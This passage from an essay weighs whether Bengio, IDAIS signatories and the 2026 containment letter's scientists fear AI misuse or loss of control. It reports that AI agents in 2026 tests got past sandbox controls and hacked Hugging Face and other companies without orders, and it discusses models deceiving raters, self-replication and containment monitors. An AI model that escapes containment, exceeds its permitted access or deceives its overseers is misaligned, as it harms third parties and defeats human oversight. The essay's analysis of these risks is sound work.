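A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) returned to the skeptics, having by then debated LeCun many times. He responded to the claims that superintelligence is impossible or far away, that it will be kind by nature, that companies can regulate themselves, and that long-term risks distract from present ones. Most of these objections concern whether there is a serious danger at all, and a skeptic could raise them against fears of misuse as well as misalignment.

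### A change of research

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that they focus on loss of control because it could be severe enough to cause human extinction, though opinions about its probability vary. They rank it first as the worst outcome, not as the soonest or most likely. The paper has 13 authors, but Bengio is the lead author and the research plan is his.

Bengio and his colleagues plan to build a system they call Scientist AI, which would be designed to understand the world without acting in it and would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists, and it could also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge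 that goals might still emerge unexpectedly and that they need to research this further.

They also admit that Scientist AI is meant to prevent accidental loss of control and that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse." Someone could keep asking it what to do next to build a weapon, carry out each answer, and report the result. The person and the question-answering system would together form an agent, even though the system had no goals of its own.

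In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to carry out the plan. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reports that it started with $30 million and more than 15 researchers. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were becoming deceptive, self-preserving and misaligned. Bengio called LawZero the result of "the new scientific direction I undertook in 2023." Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for an AI that would monitor and block other models.

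A scientist's choice of research is evidence that interviews can't provide. Calling a danger urgent takes little effort, but rebuilding a career around it means giving up years of work on other problems, and an interviewer's choice of questions can't account for that.

Fear may not be the only reason Bengio chose a project aimed mainly at misaligned agents. He has spent his career designing neural networks, so he can contribute more to a new kind of AI than to vaccines or treaties. He may also have thought that plenty of people were already working on misuse. His expertise doesn't fully explain the choice, though, because computer scientists can work on misuse too, as Aaronson did with his watermark.

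The choice is therefore fairly good evidence that loss of control is the problem he most wants to solve, but weaker evidence about which danger he thinks is most likely.

### What he said in 2026

At the beginning of 2026, Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He still worried that the wrong people might misuse even a safe system for political reasons, and LawZero had appointed a board partly to keep its work from becoming "a tool of domination." As he grows more confident that misalignment can be solved, misuse makes up more of the danger he still sees.

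By September Bengio sounded far more alarmed. AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer, and he argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the way companies train them might be the cause. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals, then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward, which may include deceiving the people who rate them. He presented these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, such behavior could get worse as models improve, unless companies change how they train them.

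A few days later he told AFP that humanity was "losing control." RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that he considered autonomous action by AI agents the central threat. He called the destruction of humanity one extreme and said that even an attack that shut down a banking system would be very serious.

On September 23 he addressed the UN Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* opens with AI agents that acted against instructions, then names three global threats: catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists, concentration of power, and loss of control. Misuse comes first but gets only a few words. He used nearly the same order in his Senate testimony, and he didn't call it a ranking either time, so the order doesn't show that he had gone back to putting misuse first.

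He was more direct at another UN event that month. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times report republished by ChinaTechNews, quotes him as saying, "What is really dangerous is uncontrolled autonomy." He thought it almost certain that some AI systems would get past our defenses if they kept improving and nobody solved alignment, but in the same discussion he said that alignment was solvable. His alarm in September is compatible with his optimism in January, because he had become more confident that a solution existed, but the events of the summer gave him reason to doubt that it would arrive in time.

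### Whether Bengio is an outsider

Bengio had been interested in catastrophic risk for about a decade before he wrote his FAQ, but had thought superhuman AI was probably 20 to 100 years away. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter to AI company employees, he admits that he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT and the thought of his children and grandchild changed his mind. He gave a similar account in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, where he recalled realizing that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

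Progress in his own field therefore convinced Bengio, but the arguments came at least partly from other people. His essay on rogue AI draws repeatedly on the AI safety literature, and his colleagues in Montreal included Krueger, who had arrived already worried about extinction.

LawZero's early donors included Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of Moskovitz's fortune and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety work for years. These donations link LawZero to effective altruism, but Bengio testified to the Senate almost two years before LawZero existed, so they can't have caused his concern.

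LawZero also has many backers outside the movement. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reports that LawZero had raised more than $35 million by August 2025. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia. In September, Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million).

This funding may also bias Bengio. His organization, LawZero, wants to raise billions more to prevent loss of control, and his letter urging people to leave AI companies also told them that LawZero needed people like them. What he wrote in 2023, before he had an organization to support, therefore deserves somewhat more weight. He already described loss of control as a potential catastrophe then, though he gave misuse nearly as much space.

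Bengio is probably an outsider, judging by how his concern began, though less clearly than Barto or Schneier. His record should mention the later funding. His signature is also not fully independent of the others. Hinton and Krueger commented on a draft of the rogue AI essay, and Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, commented on the Senate testimony. The four men had been reading and discussing the same arguments, though this doesn't mean that any of the others persuaded Bengio.

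| Entry | Bengio |
|---|---|
| Statements signed | The pause letter, the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and the containment letter |
| Soonest danger named | Deliberate misuse, which he considered already possible in 2023; by 2026, also AI agents that act against instructions |
| Likeliest danger named | No ranking; in 2026, "almost certain" that AI will get past our defenses if it keeps improving and alignment remains unsolved |
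| Worst outcome named | Human extinction after a loss of control, whether accidental or deliberate |
| AI takeover | Affirmed |
| Change over time | Thought catastrophic risks were remote until ChatGPT; gave misuse and loss of control similar space in 2023; has put loss of control first by severity since 2025 |

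## What signatories wrote together at greater length

Hinton and Bengio have also written longer texts with other scientists. The co-authors had to agree on at least some of the causes of a catastrophe, so these texts are better evidence of shared fears than a list of signatures, though they are still weak evidence of what any one co-author thinks.

### The paper in Science

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) sets out one such argument. The journal Science published the final version in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as well as people from outside computing, such as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They call it a "consensus paper," but admit in the abstract that there is no consensus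 on exactly how extreme risks from AI arise.

The paper devotes only two sentences to people who misuse AI. It states that AI could enable large-scale crime and terrorism, and that a few powerful actors could use it for automated warfare, mass manipulation and surveillance. It then devotes nearly 500 words to autonomous AI, meaning systems that can pursue goals and act in the world.

Misuse comes up again at the start of that argument. An autonomous system might have a harmful goal because a malicious person gave it one, or because well-meaning developers made a mistake. The authors blame such mistakes on flawed rewards and on training data that doesn't cover every situation, which was also the problem with the coin-collecting agent.

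Wherever the goal came from, the system might win people's trust, acquire money, and copy itself from server to server as computer worms do. It might plant flaws in software it helps to write, then exploit them to control banks, supply chains or armies. It might not need to scheme, because companies and armies might hand over control bit by bit to keep up with their competitors. The authors mention human extinction only as a possible result of losing control, not of criminals or terrorists using AI.

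Their requests to governments address misuse and misalignment more evenly, and most would help with both. The signatories want companies to register their most advanced systems, report incidents and accept outside auditors from the start of a system's development. The auditors would look for abilities such as self-replication, breaking into computers and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Developers would also have to show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits.

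The authors reserve their toughest measures for future systems that could escape human control. They want governments to be ready to license the development of these systems, restrict their autonomy in important roles, and halt work on them. The list also includes access controls and security against state-level hackers, which would mostly keep powerful AI away from people who might misuse it. The authors address misuse specifically by asking for research on tools to detect and resist influence operations, cyberattacks and biological threats.

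They also argue that defenses against misuse will come to depend on alignment, because more capable AI systems will eventually get around the defenses that people have built. Defenders will then need AI of their own, which they must first learn to make safe and aligned. If that is right, someone who worries only about terrorists using AI still has a reason to fund alignment research.

Some proposals are designed for people who disagree about the future of AI. For example, strict rules would take effect automatically if AI reached certain abilities, and relax if progress slowed. A skeptic who expects progress to stall gives up little by agreeing. The co-authors could therefore support the same measures while disagreeing about how likely a loss of control is.

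### The International Dialogues and their red lines

In October 2023, Yao and Bengio started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Chinese and Western scientists have since met five times and issued a statement each time. Not all the signatories are outsiders. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, as a signatory of the second statement.

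The IDAIS (2023) statement, from the first meeting, near Oxford, began with misuse. The signatories wrote that malicious actors could easily bypass the safety filters on AI models, which might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw "a serious risk" that future systems would escape human control, and they worried that even aligned AI could disempower existing institutions. They believed that, with these dangers taken together, AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. Unlike the Science paper, their statement didn't attribute that risk to loss of control in particular.

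The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the list as incomplete. The signatories introduced the red lines as a response to "misuse and loss of control" but didn't specify which risk each one addressed. The last column of the table classifies them using the definitions given earlier.

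| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Loss of control |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly | Loss of control |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Misuse |
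| Cyberattacks | Autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Either |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | Mostly loss of control |

Three of the five lines are mainly about AI systems that act against people's wishes. This is especially clear in the first line, which makes an exception for human approval. A criminal who told an AI system to copy itself would be giving explicit approval, so the line would do little to stop him. The line on cyberattacks covers both fears, because it applies whether or not a person ordered the attack. The line on deception would also apply to a system that hid its ability to design weapons. The wording doesn't show how much weight the signatories gave each line, and some may have cared most about the one on weapons.

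At the third meeting, in Venice, the signatories wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that "loss of human control or malicious use" could be catastrophic for all of humanity. They wanted developers to show that their systems wouldn't cross red lines like those from Beijing, but added that this would require "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines."

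The fourth and fifth statements make the same people seem to have opposite priorities. In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote about deception, saying that some AI systems already had "the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The signatories asked for safety checks by developers, red lines that countries could verify, and research on safe-by-design AI.

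In London in April 2026, the signatories wrote almost entirely about misuse. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text in English and Chinese. They predicted that, on current trends, people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They thought some damage was now likely, and that biological misuse was "not far behind." They wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure, delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities where necessary, and require screening of synthetic DNA orders. They mentioned loss of control in one sentence near the end, as one of the risks still ahead.

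The Shanghai and London statements are better evidence of what the scientists had met to discuss than of which danger they rank first. The Shanghai meeting was about deception, and the London meeting was about AI-enabled attacks. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed both statements, according to the organizers' list for Shanghai and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A reader would probably call all four misalignment-centered from the Shanghai statement alone and misuse-centered from the London one alone.

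### What Chinese signatories have said in their own names

Yao won the Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, a field in which researchers prove what algorithms can and can't do. He told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms, which makes safety all the more important as artificial general intelligence approaches. He added that several experts expected people to have trouble controlling AI smarter than they are. Jin's article doesn't mention terrorists or hackers.

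Yao's remarks lean toward loss of control, but he attributed that argument to other experts and didn't describe a catastrophe. His point about guarantees comes from his own field, which suggests he is an outsider, though he didn't say how his concern began. Most of the specific dangers in his case record come from statements he signed with others.

| Entry | Yao |
|---|---|
| Statements signed | All five IDAIS statements |
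| Soonest danger named | None in the interview; AI-enabled cyberattacks in the London statement |
| Likeliest danger named | No ranking |
| Worst outcome named | None in the interview; existential risk in the Oxford statement |
| AI takeover | Silent; he mentioned other experts' doubts about control |
| Change over time | None that he reports |

Zhang's position is no clearer from the joint texts, because he co-wrote the Science paper and signed both the Shanghai and London statements.

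Other Chinese experts raised both fears at the World AI Conference, which began in Shanghai the day after the IDAIS meeting ended. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, reported on their speeches. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. Yu Xiaohui, who runs a state-affiliated research institute, warned that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither is listed as a Shanghai signatory, but two of Yu's colleagues are, so people at his institute have publicly warned about both misuse and loss of control.

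### The International AI Safety Report

After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio has chaired both full editions. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) introduced the first edition as the work of 96 experts.

Both editions sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or misuse, includes fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as chatbots making up facts. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include lost jobs. The second edition drops subjects such as privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems.

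Malicious use takes up about 26 pages in each edition, while loss of control takes up about 10 in the first and 8 in the second. Malicious use covers four subjects and has a longer record of real incidents, so the difference in length doesn't show which danger worried the writers more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the evidence is uneven. It describes the evidence as robust for some risks, including cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but relies on theory, modeling and laboratory studies for risks that depend on capabilities AI may develop.

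For cyberattacks, the writers could cite both tests and real cases. In a US government competition, an AI system working alone found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in a break-in, leaving only the critical decisions to people. The writers thought that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but that other causes probably mattered more for stolen data and ransomware. They also cautioned that better detection might explain some of the apparent increase in attacks.

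They knew of no real cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish. But they used evidence published before December 2025, so they couldn't consider the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

There is stronger evidence that AI can provide knowledge relevant to biological weapons than that people could use this knowledge to make them. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Yet some experts argue that novices would struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

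That disagreement is hard to settle by experiment. Researchers could compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, but a realistic test of weapons work might break national laws or international treaties. They often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret. The writers therefore report "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to the danger.

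### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' disagreement about loss of control is more basic. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious." It cited the extinction statement as an example of leading researchers emphasizing loss-of-control scenarios, but noted that the statement didn't explicitly refer to loss of control. Bengio, who had signed the statement, chaired the report.

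*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a passage from the 2025 edition that describes the split in more detail. According to the passage, experts broadly agreed that AI at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but opinion on whether one would happen within the next several years "varies greatly." Some experts considered it "implausible," some "likely to occur," and others a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high potential severity."

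Experts also disagree about misuse, but over narrower questions. They agree that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, but debate how much it helps and whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Biological weapons are an intermediate case, because experts agree that AI can supply relevant knowledge but disagree about whether a novice could turn it into a weapon.

So the joint texts express more confidence about misuse, particularly cyberattacks, and the clearest recorded dissent is about loss of control. The London signatories set a one-year deadline for their prediction about hacking. This confidence doesn't mean that signatories fear misuse more, since the third group of experts in the 2025 edition thought loss of control fairly unlikely but took it seriously because of how bad it would be.

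Who helped write a text also affects how much dissent it records. Governments and international bodies nominated the report's advisory panel, and the report's senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 that more urgent harms deserved more attention than runaway AI. The Science paper and the IDAIS statements, by contrast, contain only what the people named on them were willing to support, and someone who found loss of control implausible could have declined to sign.

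### What co-authorship cannot show

An author who thought a passage was exaggerated might still have accepted it to support a proposal elsewhere in the text, much as Vardi signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line. Kahneman died before the Science paper came out, so nobody can ask him which parts mattered most to him.

Contributors to the report committed themselves to even less. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the report doesn't represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or even of Bengio as chair. The 2026 edition softens this slightly to doesn't "necessarily" represent. The advisory panel provided "technical feedback only." Being listed as a contributor is therefore no evidence that a scientist fears either misuse or loss of control.

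The wording of a joint text can vary between languages. In English, the London signatories warn of "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake." In the official Chinese translation published by Tsinghua University, the same sentence refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a signatory agreed with either figure.

The three projects also involve many of the same people. Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Song, Russell and Zhang all co-wrote the Science paper, signed at least one IDAIS statement, and served as chair or senior adviser for the 2025 report. The Science paper and the Oxford and Beijing statements all call for AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Overlapping authorship explains this better than three groups independently arriving at the same fraction.

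## The 2026 letter on AI models that hack

The containment letter, published on October 13, 2026, had a wider range of supporters than the Science paper and the International Dialogues. Its signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Jeff Clune and Gillian Hadfield, all of whom co-wrote the Science paper. But many of the others work in computer security, which studies break-ins and has little to do with human extinction. They include Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford, Lorrie Cranor, who studies privacy and security at Carnegie Mellon, and Ron Deibert, whose Citizen Lab in Toronto investigates spyware.

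The letter's full title is *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), and its website lists 420 names. Reuters reported about 400 signatories from 34 countries on the first day, and Europa Press's *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026) reported 415 a day later. The totals probably differ because people kept signing.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

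In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. During a cybersecurity test, the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. No human had told them to attack the company. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic's models had hacked three organizations during testing, Google's had hacked three companies, and a Meta model had gone online on its own and hacked another company. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case.

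The damage seems to have been limited. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (AISN), mentions a model that tried to access money without permission, and warns that the same abilities could enable much worse attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices before the scientists' letter came out. Europa Press reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training its most capable models after further incidents, and that Anthropic took all its internal evaluations offline because it couldn't guarantee that it could monitor and control its agents.

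Cyberattacks are a standard example of misuse, but these weren't misuse, because no criminal or government was behind them and nobody intended the harm. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter that if a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would "unquestionably be a crime."

The Hugging Face hack was closer to misalignment than to misuse, though of a modest kind. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue." "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said of the agent, adding that it had basically cheated. His description still fits the definition of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted its agents to do well on the test but didn't want them to attack another company along the way. If the agent in Schneier's example was misaligned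 when it canceled other people's gym reservations to get its user a place, so were OpenAI's.

Before July 2026, a scientist who named cyberattacks as the main danger from AI almost certainly had human attackers in mind. Since these break-ins, the same answer could refer to attacks that no person ordered.

### What the signatories asked for

The drafters say the break-ins can be seen either as evidence that alignment is important, because the models didn't behave predictably, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes could have prevented. A sandbox is a sealed environment where engineers can run software they don't trust. The drafters don't choose between these views, and the signatories believe that both better alignment and stronger sandboxes are necessary. They expect more incidents, with far more damage to critical infrastructure, unless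 companies change their practices immediately.

They make three requests:

- **Containment.** Organizations that develop, deploy or test models able to hack should immediately adopt highly reliable containment. At first, they should keep these models airgapped, meaning disconnected from the internet.
- **An international body.** It would set standards for alignment and for kinds of containment that allow a model more access than an airgap does. Governments and experts in both AI and security would help shape it.
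- **A record of failures.** Organizations would have to report security incidents in which containment failed. The body would keep track of them, and the reports would eventually become public.

For models that do go online, the signatories want what a model may do to depend on how well people can predict that its actions won't cause a security failure. For example, a company might let a predictable model browse freely but restrict a less predictable one to a short list of websites. The signatories mention "misaligned goals" only in parentheses, as one reason a prediction might fail, but the phrase is more explicit about misalignment than anything in the extinction statement.

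The letter is about models that escape while their owners are testing or running them. It does not mention criminals, terrorists or hostile governments, nor does it mention extinction or AI takeover. Some of its proposals would still hinder misuse, since a criminal can't rent a model that a company keeps offline.

Some computer security specialists disagree with the airgap. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that they want sandboxes to have controlled internet access, because a test under unrealistic conditions can't show what a model is able to do. The signatories partly accept this. They treat the airgap as a starting position and want the international body to work out safe ways to give models more access.

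Governments differed on the need for new oversight. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that its AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Riehl (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to oversee testing and collect incident reports.

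### The letter in the news, and two other letters

Some coverage kept only half of the letter's explanation. Landymore's (2026) headline, *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, suggests that Hinton and Bengio were reporting a machine revolt. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* reported the "irresponsible" lapse but left out the alternative explanation about alignment. Readers would probably conclude from the first headline that the signatories fear an AI takeover, and from the second article that they are criticizing careless companies.

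Reuters added that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough, an argument that doesn't appear in the letter. That argument would apply to the voluntary accord six companies had signed at the White House a month earlier. Some of the letter's signatories may well agree with it, but they didn't endorse it by signing the letter.

Two other groups published letters that summer, each emphasizing a different danger. Employees of leading AI companies wrote one, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI published the other, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, after the Hugging Face break-in.

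| Letter | Signatories | Danger emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| AI company employees, July 2026 | 1,224 at first, later more than 1,300 | AI that automates AI research and speeds up progress by an unpredictable amount |
| OpenAI's letter, August 2026 | More than 100 organizations, including Anthropic | "AI-enabled cyber attacks" on hospitals, water treatment plants and the internet |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | 420 scientists | AI models that escape from badly secured sandboxes |

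OpenAI's letter comes closest of the three to warning about misuse. It opens by predicting that attacks will spread "as models around the world become increasingly capable," and asks for a surge in defense. That emphasis suited OpenAI because it drew attention to what others might do with AI only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had attacked a company without orders. The scientists made their first request to the organizations that build and test such models.

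### LeCun and the case for developer error

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the containment letter. Reuters paraphrases him as arguing that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. It doesn't report whether anyone had asked him to sign.

LeCun's reported view is less opposed to the letter than it sounds. The signatories themselves say that one way to understand the incidents is as an engineering failure, and they don't claim that the break-ins reveal an existential risk. LeCun could have accepted most of their diagnosis and still objected to the international body or the request for more alignment research.

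There is good evidence of developer error. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the incident that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the company added no security measures. Anthropic had mistakenly left its test environments connected to the internet.

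Marcus blames OpenAI's managers and writes that the so-called rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do." This fits his 2023 warning that unreliable AI could be dangerous if people gave it enough access. But engineers train these models instead of writing out their behavior step by step, and nobody programmed them to attack Hugging Face. Careless management can't fully explain why the agents attacked, although it can explain why they had the opportunity.

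Anthropic's own explanation changed in a similar way. In July the company called its three incidents operational failures more than alignment failures. Hall reports that after finding the fourth, it looked more closely at the models and concluded that their biased reasoning and recklessness had also contributed. A misconfigured test is easier to fix than a reckless model, so Anthropic had good reason to prefer its first explanation, and its change of mind deserves some weight.

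The two explanations are compatible because a break-in needs both a model that tries to get out and a sandbox that fails to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents try to get out in one of every 1,000 tests and a tenth of those attempts succeed. A company that runs 100,000 tests would have ten break-outs. It could cut that to five by halving the number of attempts through better alignment or by halving their success rate through better sandboxes.

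The success rate also depends on the model's capability, because a stronger model will find flaws that a weaker one would miss. The Center for AI Safety argues in its newsletter that making containment robust will probably take years, and that AI is improving much faster than computer security. If so, the engineering explanation could be right about the summer of 2026 and still offer little reassurance about later models.

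LeCun's reported contrast between engineering failures and existential risks also conflates what caused the incidents with how bad such incidents could get. An ordinary operator mistake can cause a nuclear meltdown. The 2026 break-ins did limited damage, which supports LeCun on severity so far, but we can't infer from their cause how bad a future one might be.

### The reasons signatories gave

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, told Riehl that he and his colleagues were concerned about "AI models breaking containment during testing." They wrote the letter after talking with people in the AI and security communities, hoping to improve the situation.

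Lie cited the models' breakout but didn't say what caused it. His answer rules out misuse as the immediate reason for the letter, because the models weren't following a malicious person's orders. He didn't say whether the models' goals or the companies' sandboxes troubled him more, and he didn't mention extinction. The case record should list him as "silent" on AI takeover.

Bengio, Hinton and Lie signed the same text. Bengio and Hinton had made their fear of AI takeover clear in interviews and other writings, and both see a model that escapes a sandbox in 2026 as an early, mild case of something that could later end in catastrophe. Lie said nothing that commits him to either view.

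Signatories from the two fields could have had the same immediate reason for signing. A security researcher who wants to protect hospitals from attack and an AI researcher who worries about misaligned goals both have cause for alarm when a model breaks into a company unprompted. They may still disagree about what the break-in means for the future.

### Would a perfect sandbox be enough?

The two fears still seem distinct, because solving one would not necessarily solve the other. If companies had perfect sandboxes, a signatory who worried only about break-ins would consider the problem largely solved. Hinton would not, because he thinks a system much smarter than people could persuade them to let it out. If every model were perfectly aligned with its user, the AI researcher's main worry would be gone, but a security researcher would still have to deal with criminal users.

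Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, came close to stating this difference when he told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents" and that better security might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Jacob Coxon reacted differently to the same events. He resigned from Anthropic in September, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent.

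People can also want better sandboxes while rejecting the more frightening accounts of what happened. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post by Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, about a popular retelling in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Seth called the retelling "dangerously misleading" but agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing and sandboxing needed massive improvement.

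Security experts disagree about whether their usual methods will be enough. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall that 10,000 agents working together would eventually "figure out a way." Engineers built today's defenses to stop human attackers, who have to sleep. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported that other experts thought companies could largely control the threat with established security practices and were pushing back against "AI doomer" narratives. The remedies were also in dispute. Schneier, writing about the Hugging Face break-in, wanted the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking abilities, because defenders would need them.

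*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), published a week after the letter, described the two communities as clashing over how to keep AI under control and who should decide whether it is safe. That dispute would probably have been milder if the letter had reflected a shared fear, so the letter is better evidence that their remedies overlap than that their fears do.

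However, the overlap does include one substantive belief, that stronger sandboxes are not enough and AI needs to be better aligned. Several hundred scientists, many of them from computer security, agreed with this because they want to prevent break-ins, without endorsing any claim about extinction. The letter therefore supports the view that concern about misaligned AI has spread beyond the people who have long warned about it, if "misaligned" means models that do harmful things nobody asked for rather than models that take over the world.

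## Signatories from biology, security, physics and other fields

Computer security researchers, who study break-ins, signed the containment letter after AI models had broken into other people's computers. If a scientist's field always predicted their fear this well, anyone could sort the signatories of an AI risk statement by job title, with biologists under misuse and machine learning researchers under misalignment.

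The extinction statement allows a broader test because its signatories come from many fields. The Center for AI Safety's list includes Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University; Christine Parthemore, who runs a center on strategic weapons; and Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent modern cryptography. Testing whether people's jobs predict their fears requires evidence other than the jobs themselves, so we can't assume that Parthemore fears war or that Hellman fears cyberattacks.

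Titles can also mislead. The Center for AI Safety's press release groups Hellman with Hinton and Bengio as "Three Turing Award winners," though Hellman won for cryptography and the other two for deep learning. The center's list puts Aaronson, best known for quantum computing, under "AI Scientists" and Gillian Hadfield, who held an AI chair in Toronto, under "Other Notable Figures." A fair test needs signatories who have described the danger in their own words, such as the biologist Kevin Esvelt, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the robotics researcher Scott Niekum.

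### Kevin Esvelt and people who want a pandemic

Esvelt runs a laboratory at MIT and invented CRISPR-based gene drive, which lets an engineered trait spread by itself through a wild species. He explained his fears at length in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice organization, saying that "nature is not trying to kill us" but a person might be.

A natural outbreak usually starts in one place and isn't aimed at our weak points, whereas an attacker could release a virus in several places at once. Esvelt pointed out that the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. Some governments and companies hope to produce new vaccines in 100 days, but he thought even that would be much too slow for a virus with a head start.

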